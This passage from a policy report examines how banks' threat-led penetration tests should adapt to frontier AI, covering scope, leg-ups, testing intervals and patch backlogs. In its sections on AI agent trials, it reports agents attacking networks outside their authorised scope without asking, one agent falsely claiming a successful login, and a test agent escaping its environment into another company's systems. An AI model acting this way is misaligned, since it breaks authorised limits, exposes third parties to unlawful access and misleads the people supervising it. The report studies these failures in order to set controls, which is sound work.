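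Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a June note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They think the main threat to financial stability comes less from new kinds of attack than from how quickly and widely attackers can exploit a weakness in common technology. They distinguish the risk of sharing the same software from the risk of depending on the same company, which can become a single point of failure. The note gives its authors' views, not the IMF's. It doesn't estimate how many firms one breach would reach, and authorities would struggle to do so because, according to the note, there are few standard measures of dependence on suppliers.

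The IMF researchers recommend limiting the "blast radius" of a breach, the greatest damage it could do. Firms can do this by dividing their networks, restricting access rights and checking users continuously, so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. A threat-led test is a good way to check whether these measures work inside a bank. The measures reduce the damage to each bank, but not the number of banks that run the flawed product.

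### Firms below the size thresholds

The ESRB expects AI-assisted attacks to place a disproportionate burden on firms with fewer resources. Some defence costs are fixed, such as security tool licences, staff and dealings with regulators, and these firms also have less access to specialists. Many of them are probably small, and most small firms are not required to do threat-led testing.

According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, DORA never requires threat-led tests of microenterprises or of firms that may follow simplified rules on IT risk. Other firms below the thresholds still have yearly tests. The Commission restricts threat-led testing because these tests are complex and risky.

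That seems right for most small banks. A test needs an outside intelligence provider, an experienced red team, at least twelve weeks of attack and a control team that can handle an accident on live systems. It would also take up the time of experienced testers whom larger banks need. A small bank with unpatched servers would learn more per euro from a scan. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry initiatives to the use of frontier models, so that firms can respond together. This would at least spread some of the fixed costs.

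Suppliers may matter even more to small firms. Adrian and colleagues warn that financial institutions in emerging and developing economies rely more on small vendors for custom-made software, which can take longer to patch. They add that AI is less effective against custom systems, which gives these institutions partial protection. That protection may not last, because GPT-6 Astra can already analyse compiled programs without their source code, and software that few outsiders have examined may contain many old flaws.

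### Three ways to widen the tests

Authorities could respond by widening each firm's test, holding more pooled tests of suppliers, or running exercises for the whole sector. All three have some basis in published rules or recommendations, but they would uncover different problems.

| Option | What it would reveal | Cost | Danger to live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider scope in each firm's test | Routes from minor systems to critical ones, and minor flaws that become serious together | More weeks of testing, or less time for each function | Grows with each live system added, mostly at one firm |
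| Pooled test of a supplier | Weaknesses that several firms have in common | One shared attack on the supplier, but paperwork for every firm and coordination among authorities | Could spread to the supplier's other customers, inside and outside finance |
| Sector-wide exercise | Whether firms and authorities can work together when several firms fail at once | Staff time at many firms, but no red team | Little or none if the exercise takes place on paper |

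Widening the scope is legally the simplest option, since Article 26 already allows a test to cover every critical function, but it takes more time. A twelve-week attack on three functions allows an average of four weeks for each. Covering six functions would cut that to two weeks or extend the attack to 24 weeks. In practice the trade-off is less steep, because one route through the network may lead to several functions. But testers could crash any live system added to the test. Opening more entry routes while keeping the same flags, as in the marketing server example, would avoid much of the extra work.

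Sector-wide exercises carry the least risk but find the fewest flaws. Adrian and colleagues want authorities to rehearse disruption that hits several institutions and their common suppliers at once, including the effects on payments and on banks' capital and liquidity. Such exercises usually assume that the attack has succeeded, so they can reveal a missing phone number or two banks relying on the same backup supplier, but not whether an attacker could get into that supplier. They also don't show whether defenders would have noticed the attack, because the defenders know they are taking part in an exercise.

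Pooled tests come closest to addressing the problem of shared suppliers, but they are the hardest to arrange. A red team that reached a supplier's underlying systems could show several banks that they share a weakness. The team could also disrupt all of those banks at once, so it might have to stop earlier than it would when testing a single bank.

Authorities already have the information they need to choose suppliers, because every scope document they approve names the companies that run the systems behind the critical functions. Some suppliers probably appear in many of these documents. An authority could start with one of them and encourage one of its larger customers to propose a pooled test. Small banks that use the same service would benefit without undergoing a test themselves, because the supplier's repairs would apply to all its customers.

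## Running the attack: time limits, help for testers and AI tools

Once the authority has approved the scope and the scenarios, the red team has about three months to attack, whereas a real attacker has no deadline. Regulators make up for this mainly with leg-ups, which let testers skip a stage they can't complete in time.

### Why testers get weeks

A longer test would be more realistic, but it would be harder to keep secret, and the bank would have to pay specialists for more weeks. The control team would also have to manage the exercise alongside its ordinary work for longer, and the testers would have more chances to crash a live system.

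The Bank of England says that knowledge of a firm's internal network is often the hardest thing for testers to obtain legally and ethically, and that the systems behind important business services usually have little presence on the public internet. A criminal could bribe an employee for a network diagram, but a tester has to do without one or ask the control team.

Testers can sometimes get longer. If they have not fully carried out the scenarios, the Bank wants the firm to consider extending the exercise.

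AI may save testers some time. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) describes a round table that CREST, the body that certifies CBEST testers, held in Abu Dhabi in February 2026. Some of the companies there had used AI to cut the preparation and reporting stages from weeks to days. A red team that saved two weeks could use them for the attack. But a patient attacker takes months partly because an intruder who does little each day is harder to notice, and AI saves labour without shortening that wait.

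### What a leg-up concedes

CBEST testers plan their leg-ups before the attack begins. For each step, the plan lists the target, what would count as success, the help they might need, the conditions for requesting it and the expected timing. A plan might allow four weeks to gain a foothold. If the testers haven't gained one by then, the control team gives them an ordinary employee's account so they can continue.

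By handing over the account, the control team accepts that someone with more time would have got in. The rest of the test examines what happens once an attacker is inside. Those results hold whether a real attacker would have needed a year or an afternoon to get in, so this part of the design depends less than any other on how hard it is to break in. If AI makes break-ins easier, the assumption behind the leg-up becomes more realistic.

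The Bank of England applies the same reasoning to flaws that the intelligence provider finds before the attack. The provider must tell the control team immediately about any major vulnerability, and the firm may repair it. The testers can then simulate the flaw as if it were still open, so that the repair doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

A leg-up is easiest to justify at the point of entry. A later leg-up that gave the testers administrator rights would skip the stage at which the blue team was most likely to catch them. The evidence that AI makes this stage easier is weaker than for entry, as Irregular's evasion results suggest. A red team given these rights may be imitating an attacker who would have been caught.

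### What a leg-up hides

A leg-up doesn't show how quickly or how often an attacker would have got in without help. Suppose one serious attempt on a bank's outer defences has a 5% chance of success. The red team makes its attempt, probably fails, and receives a leg-up. An attacker making 20 independent attempts at the same odds would have a 64% chance of getting in at least once, and 50 attempts would raise that to 92%. At a second bank, where each attempt has a 0.1% chance, 50 attempts would give only about a 5% chance of getting in. The two test reports would probably look the same, since each would record a failed entry followed by a leg-up.

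This mattered less when each attempt took a skilled team several weeks. At the UK AI Security Institute's price of about $85 for a long run on a simulated network, 50 attempts would cost about $4,250. A large bank is a harder target than those simulations, and repeated attempts are not independent, because a model that fails once may well fail again in the same way. Each attempt also gives the blue team another chance to notice the attack. The true figure for the first bank is therefore probably well below 92%, but a threat-led test provides no way to estimate it.

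At the CBEST review workshop, testers give their opinion on what they could have achieved with more time. AI agents could replace part of this expert guess with a measurement. After the active phase, when the test no longer has to be secret, the testers could let agents keep attacking the outer defences for a few weeks and count the successes. Because the blue team would know about the attacks, the result would measure the strength of the defences but not the defenders' alertness.

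A simpler improvement would be for the control team to record, in a sentence, why each leg-up was necessary. If the testers had found a promising flaw but lacked the weeks to build an exploit, an attacker with a frontier model might have managed to build one. If they had found nothing to work on, the leg-up is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with AI-built exploits.

### Trials of AI agents against human testers

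AI might let a red team manage with fewer leg-ups if it performs well enough against real networks and alongside human testers. Researchers have now tested it in both settings.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares ten professionals with AI agents on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 to look for vulnerabilities for about ten hours, and set the agents the same task. One agent was the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to others and a separate component checks the findings. The researchers scored every valid finding by severity and by how hard it was to find and exploit.

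One version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. A cheaper version, which ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5, also submitted 11 findings, but only six were valid. It finished ahead of five of the professionals. Other developers' agents mostly did worse than the professionals. Two refused the task, and one stalled while still mapping the network.

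The human testers made far fewer false claims, with only two of their 71 submissions rejected. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the system had sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces, and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten testers found through one. But it broke into an old server that the testers abandoned because their browsers would not open its page. When the researchers gave the cheaper version hints, it found each of four flaws it had missed, which suggests that it was worse at noticing flaws than at exploiting them.

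The better agent cost $59 an hour to run and the cheaper one $18. The researchers compare this with $60 an hour for a professional, which is close to the average American salary for the job. Their participants earned about $200 an hour, closer to what a client might pay. On that basis, each valid finding cost about $290 from a person, $66 from the better agent and $30 from the cheaper one. The agents' figures leave out the wages of the researcher who watched them throughout.

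The models in that trial date from 2025, and no agent worked with a person. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people working with an agent. The researchers paired 40 testers by experience and gave each eight hours to attack a simulated company network. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, and the other could not use any AI model.

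The testers with AI produced 15.3 valid findings on average, against 5.6 for those without it. More importantly for a threat-led test, 13 of the 20 testers with AI got past the outer zone into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. However, the highest individual score went to a tester without AI. The AI cost about $7.50 per person for the eight hours.

Working alone, the same AI made 22 valid findings, more than the average for either group, but never reached an internal system. It got stuck on one web application and kept working on it. A participant whose AI had stalled on the same application told it to try another, which gave it access to an internal system. In another run the AI concluded that it had tried every route, but the participant told it to keep looking, and it got in. A third participant accepted a similar conclusion from the AI and stopped.

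| | Lin and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Live university network | Simulated company network |
| People | 10 professionals | 40 testers in 20 matched pairs |
| Time | About 10 hours | 8 hours |
| AI alone | Best agent came second overall | 22 valid findings, none on internal systems |
| People with AI | Not tested | 13 of 20 reached internal systems, against 3 of 20 without AI |
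| Cost of the AI | $18 or $59 an hour | About $1 an hour |
| Claims rejected | 18% or 45% for ARTEMIS; 3% for people | About 26% with AI; about 19% without |

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports an even lower cost from a smaller experiment, in which an AI agent attacked a practice network deliberately filled with flaws. With three successive versions of Claude Opus, each confirmed finding cost between $2.68 and $3.63. The researchers estimate that a junior tester would cost 10 to 21 times as much for the same coverage, but they did not test this with a person, and they acknowledge that using a network built to be vulnerable makes the agent look better.

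### How far the trials apply to a bank

Neither of the larger trials had a blue team trying to catch the attacker. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. In a twelve-week test inside a bank, a red team working at the pace of these agents might be caught on the first day. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (2025), a review, describes many AI scanning techniques as brute force, while human testers tend to probe more discreetly.

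The trials also lasted hours, and most of their scoring rewarded finding many flaws. A threat-led test has a few flags, and a team that reaches the payment system through one stolen password does better than one that lists fifty flaws in unused machines. The most relevant result is therefore that more people got into the internal network with AI's help. That result came from one simulated network and one model, so the size of the effect could be very different at a bank.

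AI therefore looks more useful to a red team in the parts of a test where noise doesn't matter, such as sorting through documents collected while gaining access or rehearsing an exploit on the team's own machines. The exception is a scenario that imitates a criminal group running many agents at once, where noise is realistic. The testers can run that scenario last so that it doesn't expose the quieter ones.

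### What the rules require of testers who use AI

In CREST's survey of 62 providers in 19 countries, 69% used AI in penetration testing and 76% had increased their use over the past year. Most used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini to draft reports, summarise and analyse data. Jones reports that practitioners at the round table were more cautious about using AI on live systems and in the core of a test.

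CREST began accrediting companies for their use of AI on 28 July 2026, according to its own announcement (Simpson, 2026). It added a section on responsible AI use to its general requirements, covering governance, oversight and transparency, and an AI annex to its penetration testing standard. The first ten companies have since passed (Infosecurity Magazine, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). The accreditation is optional, even for members that use AI. CREST can enforce the requirements on companies that sign up through its complaints and discipline process, its chief executive told Infosecurity Magazine (*New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*).

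This accreditation covers ordinary penetration tests. CREST still lists its additional requirements for AI in threat-led tests, and in threat intelligence, as "coming soon".

The financial authorities have written less about AI. The Bank of England describes a CBEST test as a mixture of manual and automated techniques, but its guide has no rules on AI. Some of its rules for people are hard to apply when an AI agent does the work. Certified individuals must sign off every major activity, and a firm must alert the regulators if it suspects that a provider is using underqualified staff for important parts of the test. The Bank has not explained whether an AI agent counts as staff, or how closely a certified tester must supervise one before signing off its work. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 20 AI-assisted testers worked for one working day each and together left 2,250 files of logs and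 other records. The evidence for one finding was often spread over several files.

Under DORA, testers qualify through years of experience and a record of earlier assignments, whatever tools they use. A company with an excellent agent but few experienced testers therefore does not qualify. That seems right while agents still depend on people to choose a direction. The gap is in supervision, which the authority's own staff may have to provide. The European Commission recommends at least two test managers for each test, with enough skill to challenge the testers' proposals. Before approving the plan, these managers could ask how the testers will confine an agent.

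### Keeping agents away from the wrong systems

In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 testers with AI attacked targets outside the permitted scope, compared with two of the 20 without it. The AI-assisted group made 505 such attempts and the other group made eight. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but the difference was still large without them.

The participants had told the AI what it was allowed to attack. In one run it found an off-limits network and began testing it without asking. In another it proposed such a network as one of several options, and when the participant picked it, the AI treated this as permission. It continued even after recognising that the network was outside the original scope.

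At a bank, forbidden attempts like these could be a criminal offence. The Bank of England requires testers to have permission for the systems they attack so that they do not breach the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against unauthorised access. The usual weekly progress meeting would come too late to stop such attempts, since each of those four participants made at least 85 within eight hours.

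AI agents can escape settings that are far more controlled than a bank. In July 2026, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, a test agent left its test environment and reached another company's systems. A threat-led test has no separate environment because it targets live systems that connect to suppliers and customers.

In the study by Lin and colleagues, a researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while a member of the university's IT department watched the network. A bank could have someone watch the agents, but it could not ask its network staff to help, because they are the blue team and must not know about the test. Large scans can slow a service down much as a deliberate flood of traffic would, and ARTEMIS, one of the AI systems in the study, sometimes had eight agents working at once.

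Yu and colleagues recommend technical limits rather than instructions. Software between the agent and the network would check each command against the list of authorised targets and block any aimed elsewhere. This should prevent most overreach, but an agent can still crash a system it has permission to attack. For critical systems, the control team could require a person to approve each step.

### Sending findings through an outside model

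During a test, the red team learns which of a bank's defences fail, often months before the bank can repair them. The Bank of England treats CBEST reports as highly sensitive. Firms must remove personal information and technical details such as system names and network addresses before sharing a report, even with the regulator.

An AI agent needs those same details to work. If the model runs on its developer's computers, every system name and stolen password that the agent handles leaves the testers' control. Sending such details to outside models is probably common already, given how many providers draft reports with general-purpose models. Participants at CREST's round table saw particular risk in tools that connect to external models without good documentation or controls, and said it could be unclear who was liable.

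A bank can deal with some of this in its contract with the testers. The Bank of England already expects these contracts to include minimum security and confidentiality requirements, and a control team could add terms on whose model the testers use, how long the developer keeps the data and who may read it. But the contract does not stop someone from breaking into the developer's systems.

The safer option is to run an open-weight model on the testers' own machines, so that no data leaves the team. These models are several months behind the most capable ones. That may even be an advantage when the test simulates ordinary criminals, who can download the same models, but it would understate what a state attacker can do.

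### Testers without the strongest models

Testers have to follow AI developers' terms of service, which attackers ignore. Developers block many requests that look like hacking, so they can also block legitimate tests. In the university trial, Claude Code refused the task, although ARTEMIS got the same underlying model to do it. Yu and colleagues chose their DeepSeek model partly because it would carry out authorised tests without constant interruptions.

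Access to the most capable models has also been uneven. A bank that Anthropic had admitted to Project Glasswing, which it later expanded, could look for flaws with a better model than its red team could use. A US export directive in June 2026, since lifted, suggests that access may also depend on where a bank or its testers are based. A team that plans its attack around one model could therefore lose access to it halfway through a test.

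A leg-up can replace an AI model that the testers aren't allowed to use. If the scenario portrays a state with its own frontier model, and the testers find a flaw they cannot exploit in time, the control team can give them the access that a working exploit would have provided. The test managers would have to agree, as a matter of judgement, that such an attacker could plausibly have built the exploit, but the test would no longer depend on the model developer's access policy.

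### Few providers and fewer models

CBEST firms must choose from a register of accredited companies. A small pool is a risk because a bank that hires the same red team each time may keep getting the same ideas. DORA's rule on bringing in outsiders applies only to firms that test with their own staff, and the Bank of England's CBEST guide contains no advice on how often to change providers. Changing providers also has drawbacks, because each new one has to learn the bank's systems and becomes another company that knows its weaknesses.

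AI could make a pool of testers less varied than its size suggests. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 12 of the 13 AI-assisted testers who reached the internal network got in through the same web application. Two of the three unaided testers who got in used a network gateway, which none of the AI-assisted testers managed to do. As a group, the AI-assisted testers made 104 distinct findings and the unaided testers made 62. The AI-assisted testers missed 16 of those 62, and 11 of the 16 were serious or critical.

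Two red teams from different companies might try much the same things if they rely on the same model. A bank that changes provider to get a fresh view should ask which models the old and new teams use, and have people carry out some of the attack without AI.

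## How often to test and how fast to repair

DORA requires a threat-led test at least every three years. That interval makes sense if attackers' abilities change slowly enough for the results of one test to stay informative until the next test. That assumption is weaker now that a criminal group can improve by switching to a newer AI model.

Banks have asked for less frequent tests, arguing that each one takes up specialists who are needed for urgent repairs.

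### How quickly a result goes out of date

A red team that attacks a firm for the minimum of 12 weeks in three years (about 156 weeks) is active less than 8% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which gives a rough idea of how far attackers could improve in the meantime. The table extends both that rate and the Institute's earlier estimate of eight months over several intervals.

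| Time between tests | Growth in task length, doubling every 4.7 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 6 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 34 times | 8 times |
| 3 years | 200 times | 23 times |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. After three years of growth, a model could complete tasks that take an expert about 54 hours at the faster rate, or about six hours at the slower rate. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the Institute's trend covers much less than three years. A model that can handle tasks 200 times longer is also not 200 times more likely to break into a bank. Still, at either rate, attackers at the end of the interval would be much more capable than the ones the red team imitated at the start.

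Even yearly tests would allow a sixfold rise between one test and the next at the faster rate. They would also overlap if the firm used all the time the rules allow, because a DORA test would then take about 60 weeks from notification.

Some results also stay valid much longer than others. A password in a spreadsheet is a weakness until someone removes it, however much AI improves. But if a red team failed to get through a bank's firewall in early 2026, that failure was weak evidence of security by the summer, after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. An authority could therefore reasonably wait three years before repeating the internal part of a test while checking the outer defences much more often.

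In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). In the same article, a senior executive at a large European bank worried that AI could do major damage to banking and financial markets within six months. One executive's worry is weak evidence about attackers, but a test due in 2029 would come too late for a bank that shared it.

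### What firms can do between tests

Between threat-led tests, firms must still test critical systems yearly under DORA and run automated scans of them at least weekly under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774, a Commission standard on IT risk management. These scans cannot show whether the blue team would notice an intruder, so a bank's best evidence about detection may be three years old even if it scanned for missing patches within the past week.

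Banks could use AI agents to attack their own systems routinely as part of their security work. In the university trial by Lin and colleagues, the two versions of the ARTEMIS agent cost $18 and $59 an hour. Running one continuously for a year would cost about $158,000 or $517,000, depending on the version. A large bank could afford either, but these figures exclude the cost of staff to watch the agent, check its claims and repair what it found. Buch tells banks that AI-based tools can complement their vulnerability scanning if they first assess the risks and keep people in control.

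Unlike a secret test, constant testing may also make the blue team worse at detecting real attacks. If an agent attacks the bank every day, analysts may get used to dismissing alerts that resemble its traffic, which would help a real intruder who behaved the same way. The bank could tell the blue team which machines the agent uses, but then the exercise would no longer test detection. Routine attacks by agents are therefore a better replacement for scans and ordinary penetration tests than for a threat-led test.

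A bank could also repeat a small part of the last test. Once it has repaired a weakness, testers could spend a few days trying the same route again from the same starting point. They would not need a new intelligence report or scope. If the control team told nobody else, the exercise could also show whether the blue team now caught an attack it had missed before.

The short, targeted IT inspections run by Germany's BaFin are another model. Inspectors could look at one subject, such as how a bank handles emergency patches for its firewalls. They wouldn't learn whether an attacker could get in, but they could visit several times in the three years between tests and ask about whatever had changed. The visits would still take up some of the bank's specialists' time.

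### The banks' request for a delay

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body for banks, wrote to the ECB on 26 May 2026, two weeks after a round table at which the ECB had offered to consider short-term regulatory relief. In the letter, *Frontier AI* (2026), AFME asked the ECB to delay any upcoming threat-led tests under DORA, as well as on-site inspections, and to cancel that year's IT Risk Questionnaire, a survey of banks' IT risks. AFME argued that such exercises "compete directly for specialist time and attention" and that dropping or delaying them would immediately free people for repairs, with limited effect on the ECB's regulatory aims.

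AFME gives no figures for the time a test takes, and its members have an ordinary interest in less supervision. The way a test works suggests that the burden is uneven. The control team is busy throughout, and it probably includes senior people who would otherwise help decide which urgent repairs come first. The blue team does its normal job during the attack and has extra work only afterwards, when it writes its report and takes part in the joint exercises. Delaying a test would therefore free some valuable people, but probably few of the engineers who install patches.

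Postponing a test by three months to get through a rush of patches would do little harm, since tests are already three years apart. But AFME did not propose an end date, and there is no sign that the flow of newly found flaws will stop. A bank that waited for a quiet period might wait indefinitely, without knowing whether its defenders could spot an intruder. The CBEST results and the early European ones suggest that many defenders could not.

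AFME also wants supervisors to request only aggregate information, because a bank's records of its own vulnerabilities are among its most sensitive data, and to let firms patch a vulnerability before disclosing anything about it, even to a regulator. The same concern applies to the documents that a threat-led test produces. A remediation plan lists weaknesses that the bank has not yet repaired, so slow repairs make the test more dangerous by giving a thief more time to use the plan.

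### What the ECB decided

Buch's letter to bank chief executives followed on 7 July. She told them to promptly address relevant weaknesses that the ECB had already identified through inspections, targeted reviews and its 2024 cyber-resilience stress test. Each bank also had until 31 October to submit an action plan to its Joint Supervisory Team, the group of ECB and national supervisors who oversee it. The plan had to set out concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. It had to give short-term priority to faster patching, better detection and checks on suppliers, and include longer-term work such as replacing obsolete systems.

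The ECB partly granted AFME's request. It moved the questionnaire's deadline from September 2026 to February 2027 instead of cancelling the questionnaire, and said it would consider adjusting other supervisory work, such as on-site inspections, case by case. The adjustments could include postponing repairs that supervisors had previously requested, if these fell outside the letter's priorities and needed a lot of work from the bank's IT risk staff. This would let banks deal with more urgent findings first.

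Buch did not mention threat-led tests by name. The ECB could still use its power to change a firm's testing interval to delay a test or bring it forward. Before the letter, the ECB had included threat-led penetration testing in its planned supervisory work for 2026–28, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody.

On 7 December, Buch said that the ECB was still reviewing the action plans and would share its findings and good practices with the industry, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. Neither that account nor EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026) mentions a decision on test dates. The ECB might not announce such a decision publicly. AFME had asked it to tell firms about any relief directly, arguing that public announcements could undermine confidence in the financial system. A bank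 also has to keep its test date secret from its own defenders.

The ECB already knows of many weaknesses without new tests. Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest yearly review of banks found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of them and gave nearly three-quarters poor supervisory scores. A deficiency can be anything from an incomplete inventory to an unprotected payment system, so the 92% figure is a poor measure of how easily an attacker could get in. It does support AFME's point that banks have plenty to repair before anyone looks for more weaknesses.

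### Where repairs get stuck

In a 2026 review, the FCA collected the experience of firms that were using, testing or preparing for frontier models. The firms reported that they could now find vulnerabilities in their own systems faster than they could respond to them. The review doesn't give the number of firms or flaws, and it relies on what the firms chose to tell their regulator. But firms have little reason to exaggerate their difficulties to a supervisor, unless they hope for the kind of relief that AFME requested.

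Before a firm can close a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and that an attacker could use it in that particular system. Engineers then write a fix or get one from the supplier, and test it. Managers approve the change, often through an emergency procedure, and someone checks that the fix worked and records the evidence. The FCA lists all of these stages as possible bottlenecks. AI has sped up the search for flaws, and firms told the FCA that it also helps to validate and rank them, but specialists still decide which flaws are real and which to fix first.

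Suppose a bank can safely repair 20 serious flaws a week. If it learns of 15 a week, it keeps up. If a better search tool raises that to 30, the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 520 after a year. At 60 a week, the backlog passes 2,000 within a year. The better tool does not increase the number of repairs, although it may help the bank choose which 20 to make each week.

Several firms told the FCA that they now rank flaws less by their individual severity and more by the disruption an attacker would cause by using a whole route through the network. A minor flaw on the only path to the payment system could then be repaired before a severe one on an isolated machine. Threat-led tests have always produced this kind of information, because testers report the route they took as well as the flaws along it. For a bank with a long repair backlog, this may be the most useful thing a red team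 provides.

Without knowledge of a firm's systems and good checking tools, the models can also report large numbers of flaws that are technically possible but hard to confirm. Firms said that even after experts had rejected a substantial share of the reports, the remaining genuine flaws could put considerable pressure on repair staff.

Regulators have mostly responded with advice. The FCA stresses that its review contains no new rules or expectations. It refers firms to guidance on frontier AI from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), where British authorities and the industry work together on resilience. Buch's letter lists the same guidance, dated June 2026.

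### Fixes that last

Faster repairs are of limited use if the same weaknesses come back. The Bank of England warns that quick fixes may close an immediate vulnerability but often leave the underlying weakness in place. It names poor asset management, weak identity controls and inadequate oversight of suppliers as common causes of recurring problems. Deleting a password from a shared spreadsheet takes a minute, but if staff have nowhere better to keep passwords, they will soon create another spreadsheet. This may be one reason why CBEST testers found exposed passwords in three successive years.

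The Bank advises firms to plan CBEST repairs around reductions in risk as well as completed technical tasks. A project that has installed a password vault on 80% of a firm's machines may seem nearly finished, but if the remaining 20% include the payment system, a red team could still follow its old route. Under the Bank's approach, the firm would reach its milestone when that route no longer worked. Firms should agree early on the criteria for closing a finding, and check afterwards that the repair works in practice.

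The Bank also wants firms to act on the broader recommendations in their CBEST reports, and to coordinate the repairs with their other security projects. This work takes longer than patching. A firm may need years to separate a flat network into zones, so its next test could easily come due before it has finished.

Ordinary patching is slow too. Verizon reports that 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack were fully fixed. That figure covers organisations of every kind, and large banks may well do better. But patches normally exist for the listed flaws, and organisations that leave most of them open are unlikely to do better with a longer list of less urgent ones.

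### Patching fast or keeping systems stable

A bank could repair more flaws each week by testing its patches less, but an untested patch can take down a critical function just as an attack can. Until recently, banks had some extra time. The ESRB says that researchers who find a serious flaw often give the software's maker up to 90 days to prepare a patch before they publish the flaw. Attackers then needed more time to build an exploit and adapt it to a particular target.

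Frontier models have shortened that second period. Every patch shows which part of the program the maker changed, and attackers can work backwards from it to the flaw. The ESRB reports that current models can complete the whole process in much less than a day. The time between the first use of a flaw and widespread automated attacks has shrunk from weeks to hours.

Suppose a bank takes two weeks to test and install a patch. If attackers need four weeks to build an exploit from that patch, the bank finishes two weeks before them, but if they need only one day, the bank is exposed for 13 days for each such patch. The ESRB warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which a firm cannot develop, test and install a patch in a critical system before attackers can exploit the flaw.

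Skipping tests of patches carries its own risk. In an invented example, a hurried patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage and a properly tested one has a 0.05% chance. A bank that installs 400 patches a year would then have about an 86% chance of at least one outage if it hurried them all, compared with about 18% if it tested them all. The risk grows with the number of patches, so a speed that was tolerable at 40 patches a year may not be at 400.

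The ESRB describes four approaches, none of which avoids the problem:

| Approach | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patch quickly | Attackers have less time to use a known flaw | Outages, and patches that the firm has to reverse |
| Assess and test first | Systems stay stable | Known flaws stay open in the meantime |
| Fix the most severe flaws first | The workload stays manageable | Attackers combine the minor flaws left open |
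| Adopt a new approach | It might cope better with large numbers | Severe flaws may not get fixed fast enough |

Whether to patch at once or test first probably depends on the system. A bank can patch an internet-facing gateway within hours if it has a spare to switch to should the patch fail. The core system that records customers' balances sits behind several other defences and is hard to restore, so the case for testing first is stronger. This fits the ECB's advice to start with the perimeter. Buch also wants banks' procedures for approving changes, and their contracts with suppliers, to allow rapid repairs according to risk.

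Rules contribute to the delay. The ESRB notes that regulations require firms to follow structured procedures for managing, testing and validating changes. These procedures protect stability but can slow defensive measures. AFME asked supervisors to let firms adjust their limits on service downtime to allow patching, which raises the separate question of how long a critical function may be unavailable.

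Detection involves a similar choice. A blue team that waits to confirm an intrusion gives the attacker more time inside, while an automatic response may shut down a service because of a false alarm. A threat-led test can show how long the blue team takes to act, but not how often an automatic response would disconnect a legitimate user, since testers produce only attacks. The bank would have to find that out during ordinary operations.

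A bank cannot make some repairs itself. If a supplier has not produced a patch, the bank can only switch the product off, isolate it or watch it closely. Outside providers played a part in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, according to EconoTimes. Clancy (2026) reports in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that European authorities faced calls in early December to develop "quick and dirty" answers to AI-driven attacks and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

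Banks can make time for repairs without giving up tests by pausing other system changes. In December HSBC put non-mandatory system changes on hold to support its cybersecurity work, EconoTimes reports. A freeze like this frees engineers and leaves fewer changes that could go wrong at the same time as an urgent patch. It delays products and improvements, but the bank bears the consequences itself, whereas postponing a test also leaves its supervisor with less information.

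### Whether another test helps

If a bank has repaired 15 of the 40 weaknesses found in its last threat-led test, it would probably learn little from a second full test. The red team could use any of the other 25, and its report would repeat much of what the bank already knows. If the team took a new route, it would add to a list that the bank is already too slow to work through. For this bank, AFME is largely right, and the specialists should repair the 25 first.

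The argument is weaker for detection. A bank that cannot patch quickly must assume attackers will sometimes get in, so it depends more on noticing them. Improving detection may mean adjusting tools and training analysts, which a bank can often do sooner than it can replace an old system. If the last test was years ago, or the bank has since changed its monitoring, a short secret exercise that starts with a foothold inside the network would be worth the specialists' time even with a long repair backlog.

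Comparing one test with the next is also hard. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to use a different provider for each CBEST assessment, and regulators will ask why if a firm has not. A new team brings new ideas, but if it doesn't follow an old attack route, the bank may have repaired that route or the team may never have tried it. Asking the new team to retry a few of the old routes would show whether those had been repaired, and would take little extra work.

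Letting banks postpone tests while repairs are unfinished would reward the slowest ones, since a bank could put off its next test by leaving the last one's findings open. With no deadline for the repairs themselves, little in the testing rules would stop this. An authority could instead grant a delay in return for deadlines for closing particular findings, and send testers to retry those attack routes at each deadline. A bank that had closed its findings would be ready for a full test, and with AI models improving at their recent pace, there would be a good case for holding it well before the three years were up.

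## How long a bank may be down

Some attacks will succeed however quickly a bank patches, so regulators also require firms to decide in advance how long a critical function may be down. A threat-led test can show that an attacker could stop a bank's payments, but it rarely shows how long the bank would take to restart them.

### Tolerances and recovery targets

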